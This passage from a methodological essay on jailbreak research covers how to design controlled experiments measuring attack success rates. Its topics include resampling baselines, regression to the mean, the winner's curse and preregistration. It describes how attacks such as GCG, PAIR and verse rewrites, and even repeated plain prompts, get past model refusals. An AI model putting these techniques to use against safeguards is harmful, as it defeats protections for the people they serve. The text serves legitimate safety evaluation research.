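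The formula holds for a single request. For a dataset, the result also depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If 5% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, eleven tries per request still give an ASR of 5%.

Real datasets fall somewhere in between. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack called DeepInception, which wraps a request in science fiction, on an older open model called Vicuna. Its ASR was 32% with one try per request and 66% with five. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each try, five tries would have given 85%. A one-try ASR therefore isn't enough to calculate what the same prompts would score with more tries, so researchers have to run those tries.

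### What plain prompts achieve with enough tries

Extra attempts can give a jailbreak a large advantage, as in a published comparison where one jailbreak got 392 answers per request and the other got one. The first, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It used 49 settings with eight answers each, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The other, GCG, spent 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the request, then got a single answer. On Llama 2 13B, the attack success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

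Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They suggest that a fairer test would have taken 392 of GCG's 500 candidate strings and counted GCG as successful if any of them worked.

They also repeated the experiment with 49 answers at every setting. With one try, the ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are), while with 49 tries it rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests *less* likely to succeed on a given try, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, and small chances add up over many tries.

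An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries per request, against plain prompts with one try. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study, the ASR was 31% for the plain prompts, 88% for the best jailbreak, and less than 60% for many of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 83%.

That figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. The 160 prompts are the set that includes a request for tips on using dating apps, and 2.0 is a very high temperature. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe answers 64% of the time. But the jailbreaks also had about 50 tries on these prompts, so their ASRs have some of the same weaknesses. The judges weren't identical, so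 either rate, 83% or 88%, could be the higher one if the same judge scored both.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without changing a word, and judged the answers in several ways:

| What counted as success | One try | At least one of 100 tries |
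|---|---|---|
| No typical refusal phrase in the answer | 0% | 100% |
| A trained classifier's verdict | 0% | 80% |
| A judge model using the StrongREJECT criteria | 0% | 50% |
| One researcher's informal reading | – | About 42% |

Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. But the two strictest methods still suggest that the model would eventually answer 40% to 50% of the requests it had first refused. Nguyen and colleagues also tried eight jailbreaks on this model, with between 1 and 25 answers per request. The best reached 30% under the StrongREJECT criteria. A hundred plain tries beat every jailbreak, but this time the comparison was unfair to the jailbreaks, which had at most 25 tries per request.

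### The resampling control

The obvious remedy is a resampling control, which gives the plain prompt as many tries as the attack. Write αₖ for the probability of at least one harmful answer in k tries. As before, τ is the attack and I leaves the prompt as it is. Then

αₖ(τ) − α₁(I) = [αₖ(I) − α₁(I)] + [αₖ(τ) − αₖ(I)].

The left side is the effect a paper reports when it compares k tries of an attack with one try of the plain prompt. The first bracket is the gain from trying again, and the second is the gain from the attack when both arms get the same number of tries. For the rewriting that does nothing, the first bracket is 38 points and the second is zero. Measuring both gains requires two plain-prompt baselines, one with a single try and one with k tries at the same model settings. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running both baselines.

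Attacks being compared also need the same number of tries. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request had an ASR of 64% when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each, twice DeepInception's 32% with one try. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five answers, the rewording attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The limit also left the rewording attack with one starting point instead of five, so the reversal isn't due to the number of tries alone. Even with the same number of answers, the rewording attack makes additional model calls to write and check its prompts.

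Resampling the same prompt can be too weak a control for an attack that uses many different wordings. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, repeating a prompt at minimum randomness never turned a safe outcome into a harmful one, but ordinary rewordings sometimes did. An experimenter who tries eleven poems per request, but only resamples the plain prompt at minimum randomness, would attribute to verse any success that eleven arbitrary rewordings could also have achieved. Eleven neutral paraphrases would be a fairer control. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly suggest a tougher baseline than resampling, in which a simple attack randomly changes the prompt before each try.

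### Keeping only the prompts that a model refused

Many researchers test jailbreaks only on requests that the model refuses in plain form. Huang and colleagues make this a rule for their benchmark. But a model that refuses a request once might not refuse it again.

Suppose 500 prompts never succeed and another 500 succeed 20% of the time, so the true ASR is 10%. The experimenter sends each prompt once and discards the roughly 100 that succeed. The remaining 900 or so have a recorded baseline of zero, but about 400 of them still have a 20% chance of succeeding. If the experimenter sends all 900 again unchanged, about 80 will succeed, for an ASR of 8.9%.

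A rewriting that does nothing would also get an ASR of 8.9%, and the paper would report an effect of 8.9 points. If that rewriting also gets eleven tries, its ASR will be about 41%, compared with a recorded baseline of zero.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Further screening removes the problem only slowly. The ASR on a plain repeat would still be 7.8% after a second round, and it would take ten rounds to get it below 2%. Sending the surviving plain prompts again alongside the attack and using that fresh rate as the baseline takes much less work.

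Clinical trials have the same problem. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and Krogsbøll and colleagues note that trials are most likely to enrol them at that point. Many would have improved anyway. Trials of pain treatments often require a minimum level of pain, such as 4 out of 10, and *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* explains that the higher this threshold is, the more the results will regress to the mean. Troy (2020), in *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, warns that early trials without a control group are especially vulnerable if they select patients for extreme values of the outcome they later measure. Screening prompts for refusal is the same kind of selection, since it admits only prompts with the lowest possible value of the outcome.

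In a randomised trial, both groups regress toward the mean by about the same amount, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of the effect. Resending the plain prompts provides the same control in a jailbreak experiment. *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures*, a study of arthritis trials, suggests measuring patients several times before treatment, which would correspond to sending each plain prompt several times.

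When refused prompts are rerun unchanged, some refusals disappear only because the model's answers vary by chance. If the model gave the same answer every time, a plain repeat would show no regression, but screening would still favour wordings that happen to trigger refusals. A new wording of the same request might then succeed just because it is new. A neutral paraphrase can detect this effect, which a fresh baseline misses because it reuses the original wording.

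Selecting successes causes the opposite bias. The researchers who took poems apart edited only poems that had succeeded and prose that had failed. If the model's answers varied between runs, some of those poems would have failed and some of that prose would have succeeded on a second try without any editing.

### The winner's curse

An experimenter might try ten styles on 100 requests each and report the best. If all ten have a true ASR of 10%, the best will still score about 15% on average, by chance. This is called the winner's curse. The style with the highest score has usually been lucky, so its score overstates its true ASR. The same happens when an experimenter reports only the best of several templates, or only the model on which an attack works best.

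Selecting for statistical significance can also inflate the measured effect, even when a researcher tests only one style. With 200 separate requests in each arm and ASRs near 10%, a difference has to reach about 6 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is 3 points, any significant increase will overstate it by a factor of about two or more. Estimates closer to the true effect will not be significant and may never be published.

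Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, argued that newly discovered effects throughout medical research tend to look too large even when they are real, because small studies have to clear a threshold and because researchers can choose among several analyses and report selectively. One of his examples is a 70-gene test that predicts the course of breast cancer. It was almost perfect in the first study and did well again in 19 new patients. In a later group of 307 women, it still identified 90% of those with a poor outcome but correctly classified only 40% of the others.

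Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the size of the exaggeration using 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated that half of the trials had at most a 13% chance of detecting their treatment's true effect. A result that only just reaches significance typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7. If a trial with a 13% chance of detecting the effect does reach significance, the expected factor is 2.9. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, conclude from similar data that significant results seriously overestimate treatment effects and that attempts to replicate them often fail to reach significance.

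These factors don't apply to the larger jailbreak experiments. With 1,200 prompts in each arm, a typical model's total effect in the poetry study has a standard error of less than 2 points, so sampling luck can't account for much of a 35-point rise. The winner's curse matters more for small effects and small datasets. In Panda and Rai's study, for example, part of the best style's small lead over the original prompts may be luck.

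This inflation also affects individual jailbreak prompts. Many automated attacks keep trying until a judge flags an answer as harmful and then save the prompt as a success. Medical researchers face the same bias when they stop a trial early because the results look good. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* explains that trials with a lucky run of results are the most likely to reach the stopping point.

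Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested how reliably such prompts work. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. The rates did not fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the cause was randomness in the judge, not in the target model.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published ASRs are systematically inflated, but requiring the judge to flag an answer ten times out of ten is a very strict standard. A judge that correctly flags a harmful answer 90% of the time would flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Their test sets were also small, with as few as ten prompts. Judging each saved prompt afresh and reporting the average would be a less drastic correction.

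### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The general remedy for the winner's curse is to pick the best style on one set of requests and measure its ASR on a separate set. In the example with ten equal styles, the winning style's measured ASR would fall from 15% to about 10%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows the problem in harmless tasks. A language model wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time, and the researchers compared each version's score on the set used to select the best one with its score on separate test questions. For selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the best version's gain shrank on the test questions by roughly the amount expected from sampling noise.

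Statisticians can also shrink an estimate towards zero, by an amount based on how large effects in the field usually are. Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) tested this in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, using a simulated copy of 18,368 trials. The average trial overstated the size of its effect by 0.10 standard deviations, and the average significant trial by 0.21. Shrinking the estimates reduced the average overstatement among significant trials to about zero. Jailbreak researchers have no comparable database of effects measured against proper controls, and new test requests cost far less than new trial patients, so a separate test set is more practical for them.

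The judge that helps choose an attack shouldn't also give the final verdict, because selection will favour answers that this judge wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a different scorer to choose attacks lowered the attack success rate only modestly. But their scorer and judge had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

A fair comparison also gives the rival attack the same opportunity for selection. A researcher who picks the best of ten versions of their own attack but runs the rival attack with its default settings repeats the drug companies' mistake with doses.

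### Do published success rates replicate?

If luck and selection greatly inflated published ASRs, other researchers should get lower ones. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025; first posted in 2024) found lower rates in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, where they tested five attacks on ten open models under common conditions. Each model had a standing instruction to be safe, and a filter blocked prompts whose word sequences were more unusual than 99.9% of real text.

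Even without the filter, GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B only 36% of the time, well below the two conflicting rates published earlier (57.0% and 45.4%). Averaged over the ten models, PAIR succeeded 13% of the time with or without the filter. PRS still had a high success rate, averaging 89% without the filter and 82% when the researchers adapted it to get past the filter. The lower rates don't necessarily show that the original figures were inflated, because the safety instruction also made the models harder to attack.

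Huang and colleagues found an even larger drop. On their benchmark, the best of the attacks with reported ASRs above 90% reached only 30.2%. They used different questions and a stricter definition of success, which required the answer to contain particular items that an attacker would need. Much of the drop may reflect this definition rather than a failure to replicate.

The closest thing to a true replication found no inflation in published ASRs on average. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the papers on 30 attacks, write code for each attack and run it under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. The new ASRs were on average 0.26 points above the published ones. Individual results differed from the published figure by 5.7 points on average, and ranged from 16 points below it to 20 points above.

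This average is slightly too favourable. When a reproduction fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, a second agent looked for errors and tried to fix them, but no one did the same for reproductions that scored too high. The second agent worked on six attacks, and their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without this step, the overall average would still have been very close to the published rates, between one and two points below them.

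Access to the original code also raised the agents' success rates. For five attacks with a published average of 77.0%, the agents reached 66.5% working from the papers alone and 86.3% when they could also read the code. Someone who had only the papers might have concluded that the published rates were inflated by about 10 points, when the shortfall came from details missing from the papers. This is a reason to distrust low ASRs reported for a rival's attack unless the researchers used the rival's code.

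Fang and colleagues' result is good evidence that published ASRs are mostly repeatable, which counts against the claim that they are largely luck, but it isn't evidence that they measure the effect of the attack. The reproductions followed the original rules, so an attack that originally got many tries got them again, and the judge was often the same model or a similar one. Reproductions like these repeat the original biases, so an inert rewriting that scored 43% because it got eleven tries would score about 43% again.

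### Real attackers also try again

One objection is that real attackers try again after a refusal, switch templates and keep whatever works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing with a single try underestimates the danger, because an attacker can automate thousands of tries.

They also show that the best attack for one try may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower ASR than a more sophisticated one on the first try, but a higher ASR by the fifteenth. This is again because requests differ in their chance of success. An attack that gives most requests a small chance gains more from repetition than one that always works on some requests and never on others.

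Feng and colleagues use this to predict the results of tests that would be too expensive to run. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded then falls in a predictable way:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^a

Here n is the number of tries in the test, N is the number of tries to predict for, and a comes from fitting the curve to the test results. A small a means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, so more tries raise the success rate slowly. If half the requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 80% will succeed within 1,000. Their predictions for 1,000 tries from the results of 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

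The objection is right that a company whose attackers can make a thousand tries needs to know α₁₀₀₀(τ), because a one-try ASR would dangerously understate its risk. The company also needs to know α₁₀₀₀(I), because blocking poems will do little good if repeating the plain request works nearly as well. But the objection doesn't justify subtracting a one-try baseline from the many-try result and attributing the difference to verse. Attackers can repeat plain requests too, so the gain from verse is αₖ(τ) − αₖ(I), where k is the number of tries they can make.

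An attacker who can use whichever of eleven styles works on a request also benefits from having all eleven, so the share of requests on which at least one style works is a valid measure of that attacker's success. An attacker who instead picks the style with the best past results and applies it to new requests will succeed at that style's true rate, which a separate test set estimates.

Counting any success in k tries also assumes that the attacker can recognise it. Someone who asks for computer code can run each answer and keep the one that works, but someone who has never baked may not be able to pick out the one correct cake recipe among 100. The company running the model may also block a user who keeps sending the same refused request. The definition of the estimand should therefore include the attacker's ability to check answers and the number of tries before a block, along with k.

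## How should an experiment with proper controls be designed and analysed?

An experimenter can choose the controls by first writing down the claim they hope to make:

| Claim | Control it needs | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "This attack works" | Original-prompt control, with as many tries as the attack | αₖ(τ) − αₖ(I) |
| "Verse works better than rewording" | Several sets of neutral paraphrases | α(τ) − α(π) |
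| "Metre itself matters" | Matched control: prose with the poem's length, imagery and vocabulary | α(τ) − α(c) |
| "Model A is safer than model B" | The same prompts, tries and judging standard for both models, plus harmless requests | The difference between the two models' rates |

In the last row, each model is the other's control, so everything else has to stay the same. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak of each would cost. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300 per model, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, instead fixes the number of attempts and reports the chance of a break within one attempt. The two measures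 could rank the same models differently, because some models may resist a single attempt much better than a long series of them.

A model that refused every request would get the top score on either measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that avoids this by also scoring how well models answer harmless requests.

### A worked example with four arms

Suppose an experimenter takes 200 requests about baking, the forbidden topic, and sends each one in four forms. The results, which are invented, look like this:

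| Arm | ASR | Rise over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8% | – |
| Neutral paraphrase | 14% | 6 points |
| Matched prose | 30% | 16 points |
| Verse | 43% | 13 points |

The total effect of 35 points splits into three steps:

α(τ) − α(I) = [α(π) − α(I)] + [α(c) − α(π)] + [α(τ) − α(c)] = 6 + 16 + 13.

Replacing the dataset's wording adds 6 points. Matching the prose to the poem's length, ornateness and vocabulary adds another 16, and turning that prose into verse adds another 13. An experimenter who ran only the first and last arms might attribute all 35 points to metre and rhyme, which account for only 13 here.

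That share depends on the order of the steps, though the total stays at 35 points. The experimenter could have put the plain paraphrase into verse first, keeping its everyday words, and added the ornate language afterwards. If the plain verse had an ASR of 18%, metre and rhyme would contribute 4 points and ornate language 25.

Both splits are correct. Metre adds 4 points to plain language and 13 to ornate language, so its effect depends on the style of the text. Averaging the two gives 8.5 points, which is not the effect on either style. The experimenter should therefore describe the last step as the effect of metre *on ornate prose*, and should include the plain-verse arm if the interaction matters to the claim.

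### Comparing answers to the same request

Each base prompt appears in all four arms, so the experimenter can compare the arms prompt by prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this over comparing overall scores, because it removes the effect of differences in question difficulty.

Of the 200 requests, 60 succeeded as matched prose and 86 as verse. Suppose that 45 succeeded in both forms, 15 only as prose and 41 only as verse. The requests that had the same result in both forms don't help to show which form works better, which leaves 56. If metre made no difference, each of the 56 would be as likely to favour prose as verse. The chance that at least 41 would favour verse is then

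p = Σ C(56, k) × (1/2)⁵⁶, summed from k = 41 to 56,

or about 0.0003. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The 95% interval for the difference is 13 points plus or minus 7. Treating the two arms as unrelated sets of requests would give plus or minus 9.

### Treating prompts as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. As *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains, researchers commit it when they ignore variation among words or sentences and treat the ones they tested as if they were the whole language. Testing more people on the same sentences makes the result for those sentences more precise, but doesn't show that it holds for other sentences.

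In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that tests that ignore a source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate would then have a rate of at least 50%.

Bisconti and colleagues gave each of 20 hand-written poems to 25 models, and 62% of the 500 answers were harmful. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be plus or minus 4 points. But answers to the same poem tend to resemble each other. The ASR of individual poems ranged from 24% to 84%, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points. Treating the poems as the sample gives a standard error of 16.8/√20 = 3.8 points and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 8 points.

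Another way to see this is to work out how many independent answers the 500 are worth:

effective number = N / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

N is the number of answers, k is the number per poem, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same poem. Here ρ is about 0.08, so the 500 answers carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. If every model had answered every poem ten times, the naive interval would have shrunk to plus or minus 1.3 points, but the interval based on poems would have stayed close to plus or minus 8 points.

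The right interval depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Even the 4-point margin is too wide for a claim about only these 20 poems and 25 models, because no other poems or models are involved. The 8-point margin is better for a claim about similar poems, but it still understates the uncertainty because Bisconti and colleagues selected the poems by hand rather than at random.

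Treating the models as a sample too would widen the margin to about 14 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues for treating prompts as random and models as fixed, because researchers usually pick models deliberately and don't mean to generalise to others. That is reasonable for a paper about 25 named models, but a paper that draws conclusions about safety training in general needs the wider margin.

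### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that handles several sources of variation at once. For the four-arm experiment with a single target model, it could be

log-odds of a harmful answer = μ + βₐ + uᵢ + vᵢₐ + wᵢₐⱼ.

Here μ is a constant, βₐ is the effect of arm a, and uᵢ reflects how easily base prompt i succeeds in any form. The term vᵢₐ allows the effect of the arm to differ between prompts, and the last term covers variation specific to rewrite j of that prompt. The arms are fixed effects because they are the conditions being compared. The other terms are random effects, modelled as draws from a wider population. Leaving out vᵢₐ assumes that verse helps every request equally, and usually makes the interval too narrow.

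The log-odds scale can change which step appears to have the largest effect. In the worked example, metre adds more percentage points than paraphrasing (13 versus 6) but multiplies the odds of success by slightly less (1.8 versus 1.9). The experimenter should convert the results back to ASRs before describing how much each step contributes to the total effect.

NIST found that mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. An experimenter who doesn't want to make those assumptions can use the bootstrap, as Yang and colleagues do for flip rates. They draw prompts at random from their dataset, with replacement, recalculate the difference and repeat this 1,000 times. Each time they draw a prompt, they include its results from both conditions. If a prompt has several rewrites and answers, all of them should stay together too.

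### Looking at individual prompts

Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, thinks this emphasis on averages is misguided. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), he argues that researchers should choose test materials to rule out rival explanations, not to represent every possible text. Five to ten well-chosen items can then be more than enough. He also recommends plotting the effect for each item beside the variation expected from chance alone.

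One example is a study of when people find it acceptable to reveal someone else's secret. Its 20 pairs of stories described the same act as either intentional or unintentional. On average, people found it more acceptable to reveal intentional acts, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from the pair about a man who cut himself either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that readers wanted to get him help, which has little to do with punishing bad behaviour.

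Plotting the ASR of each of the 20 poems would also show differences between topics. The six poems about cyberattacks averaged 78%, and the other 14 averaged 55%. Plotting the difference between each poem and its matched prose could help an experimenter find the prompts with the largest effects, which might be due to a lost detail or a softened word.

Other researchers recommend far more items. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting small effects could take more than 100. The recommendations differ partly because the experiments have different purposes. A few careful comparisons can show *why* verse works, but estimating a precise average over many kinds of request takes a large sample. Psychologists also have to avoid tiring their participants, which isn't a concern with models, so a jailbreak experiment can use hundreds of requests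 and still plot each one.

Researchers should choose requests using a rule that someone else could repeat. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes dividing the possible materials into groups and sampling from each. Jailbreak requests could be grouped by both the type of harm and how blunt the wording is.

Anyone who replicates the experiment should write new poems as well as collect new answers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the same advice for psychology, because the original result might have come from peculiarities of the original materials.

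### How many prompts, rewrites and answers?

Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that using too few materials can also undermine the claim about what an experiment tested. If each request has only one matched prose version, a quirk in its wording can look like an effect of metre. The experimenter therefore needs several rewrites of each request and several answers to each rewrite.

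For n base prompts, m rewrites of each and r answers to each rewrite, the variance of an arm's ASR is roughly

σ²ₚ/n + σ²ᵣ/(nm) + σ²ₐ/(nmr),

where the three σ² terms are the variances between base prompts, between rewrites of the same prompt, and between answers to the same rewrite. Suppose they are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.095, which fits an ASR of 43%. A budget of 1,000 answers then gives these margins:

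| Base prompts | Rewrites of each | Answers to each rewrite | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | ±7.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | ±6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | ±3.1 points |

Adding base prompts improves precision most, because each one also brings a new rewrite and a new answer. Collecting more answers to the same text improves it least.

Repeats are still useful for judging individual prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one answer per prompt, researchers can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. This is a serious problem when identifying which poems work, but it matters much less for an average over 1,200 poems, where most of the random variation cancels out.

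The formula does not account for the habits of whoever writes the poems. The experimenter should therefore use at least two or three writers, such as different models or a person, and have each of them write both the poems and the matched prose.

A reasonable design might have 200 base prompts, three rewrites of each in every rewritten arm, and two answers to each rewrite. Sending each original prompt six times would give the original-prompt arm as many answers as each rewritten arm. The total would be 4,800 answers per target model, twice as many as in the poetry study.

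To choose the number of base prompts, the experimenter needs to guess δ, the difference between two arms, and ψ, the share of prompts that succeed in only one of them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, with one answer per prompt in each arm,

n ≈ 7.85 × (ψ − δ²) / δ².

In the worked example, metre adds 13 points and the share of prompts that succeed in only one of the two forms (ψ) is 28%, so about 120 prompts would be enough to detect the effect. Detecting the 6-point effect of paraphrasing would take about 300 prompts if ψ is 14%, and detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,300 if ψ is 15%. With 200 prompts, the experimenter would probably detect the effect of metre but would miss the effect of paraphrasing about a third of the time. Extra rewrites and answers would somewhat improve the chance of detecting each effect.

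### Fixing the plan in advance

The design leaves many choices open, including how to order the controls, which prompts to discard for intent drift, and which comparison matters most. In a preregistered study, researchers record these choices before collecting data. *Best Practice* (2026) calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. It was published by NAAIMES, an international network for evaluating AI whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The paper suggests drafting even the report of the results before starting work with the model under test.

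NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators refine their prompts on different questions from those they use for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for testing, but says the absolute size of each set matters more. In a jailbreak experiment with 250 requests, that split would leave only 50 to 75 for testing, too few to detect the 13-point effect reliably. Tuning on 50 and testing on 200 would probably be better.

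The code-repair study *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, July 2026) combined preregistration with placebos to test whether small code-writing models can use information about their own errors. When a program fails its tests, people often show the model what went wrong and let it try again. The next attempt might succeed because of that information, or just because the prompt has changed.

İşcan therefore added a placebo prompt with the same task and layout but no facts about the error, and a decoy prompt with facts from a different task. Each arm got four tries at each of 40 tasks. The preregistered rule required the arm with the real error information to solve at least three more tasks than the baseline and at least five more than both the placebo and the decoy. A gain over the baseline alone would have suggested that the prompt's form, rather than its information, was responsible.

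Ten tasks were solved with the real information and 12 with the placebo, so the method failed to beat it. İşcan had committed in advance not to treat a tie as evidence that two arms were equivalent, and so reports only that the experiment didn't confirm a benefit.

A pilot showed that the placebo mistakenly left out the task as well as the error, which would have made the placebo far too easy to beat. İşcan corrected it and recorded the change. Preregistration allows such corrections and makes them visible to readers.

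It also can't make up for a small sample. If the true advantage over the placebo had been exactly five tasks, the observed advantage would have fallen short of five nearly half the time. A result could also have met the five-task requirement without being statistically significant. İşcan used the Holm correction, which guards against false positives when there are several tests. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, or 0.017. If the real information had solved five tasks that the placebo didn't, and the placebo had solved none that the information didn't, p would have been 0.031.

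The same kind of rule would work well for poems. The experimenter would claim that metre gets requests past safeguards only if verse beat both the original prompt and the matched prose by margins chosen in advance.

### What to report

Jailbreak researchers have no widely accepted reporting standard. NAAIMES guidance explicitly excludes safeguard testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in early 2026, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

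MLCommons's *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for testing each system on the base prompts before the transformed ones, documenting how the attacks were generated, and using several variants of an attack where necessary. This protocol is suited to testing whether an attack works, but it can't show which feature of the attack is responsible because it has no arm with paraphrased or matched prompts.

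Medical journals have long used CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. It comes with a diagram of how many patients entered each group, dropped out and reached the analysis. A short version for jailbreak experiments could ask for:

- the estimand, including what counts as harmful, which requests the result should apply to, and how many tries the attacker gets;
- the reason for each control, and how the experimenter produced its prompts;
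- the number of base prompts at every stage, from selection through refused or drifted rewrites to the final analysis, for each arm;
- the number of rewrites and answers, with the model version, provider, dates and settings;
- the judge's error rates in each arm, and whether it could tell the arms apart;
- the ASR in every arm, the paired differences, and intervals that treat base prompts as the sample;
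- the results for each base prompt, at least as a plot;
- the preregistered plan and every departure from it.

Researchers can withhold the harmful prompts and still publish harmless examples made in the same way, as Bisconti and colleagues did with the cake poem. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to keep complete logs of both the target model and the judge. An independent researcher with access to these logs could then rejudge the answers without rerunning the experiment.

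### What to cut when money is short

Generating the extra answers often takes the least effort in a four-arm experiment. Writing matched prose takes skill, and people have to check every rewritten arm for drift and review the judge's verdicts in each arm. Going from two arms to four roughly doubles the work of reviewing verdicts.

If the experiment is too large, the experimenter should test fewer models before dropping an arm. The poetry study collected about 60,000 answers from 25 models in two arms. About the same number would cover 12 models in four arms, with 200 base prompts, three rewrites of each prompt in each arm and two answers to each rewrite. The experimenter should next reduce the number of repeated answers to each rewrite, unless the claim concerns an attacker who can try many times.

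If the experimenter has to drop an arm, the choice depends on the claim. If the claim is about metre, the neutral paraphrase should go. Comparing verse with matched prose would still give the 13-point difference, and the experimenter would lose only how the other 22 points divide. If the claim is that verse beats ordinary rewording, the matched prose can go instead. The original prompt is worth keeping in both cases, because nobody has to write it and the total effect can't be calculated without it.

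A compromise, which psychologists call planned missingness, is to run the less important arm on a random half of the base prompts, chosen in advance. Comparisons with that arm become less precise, but the other comparisons keep their full sample.
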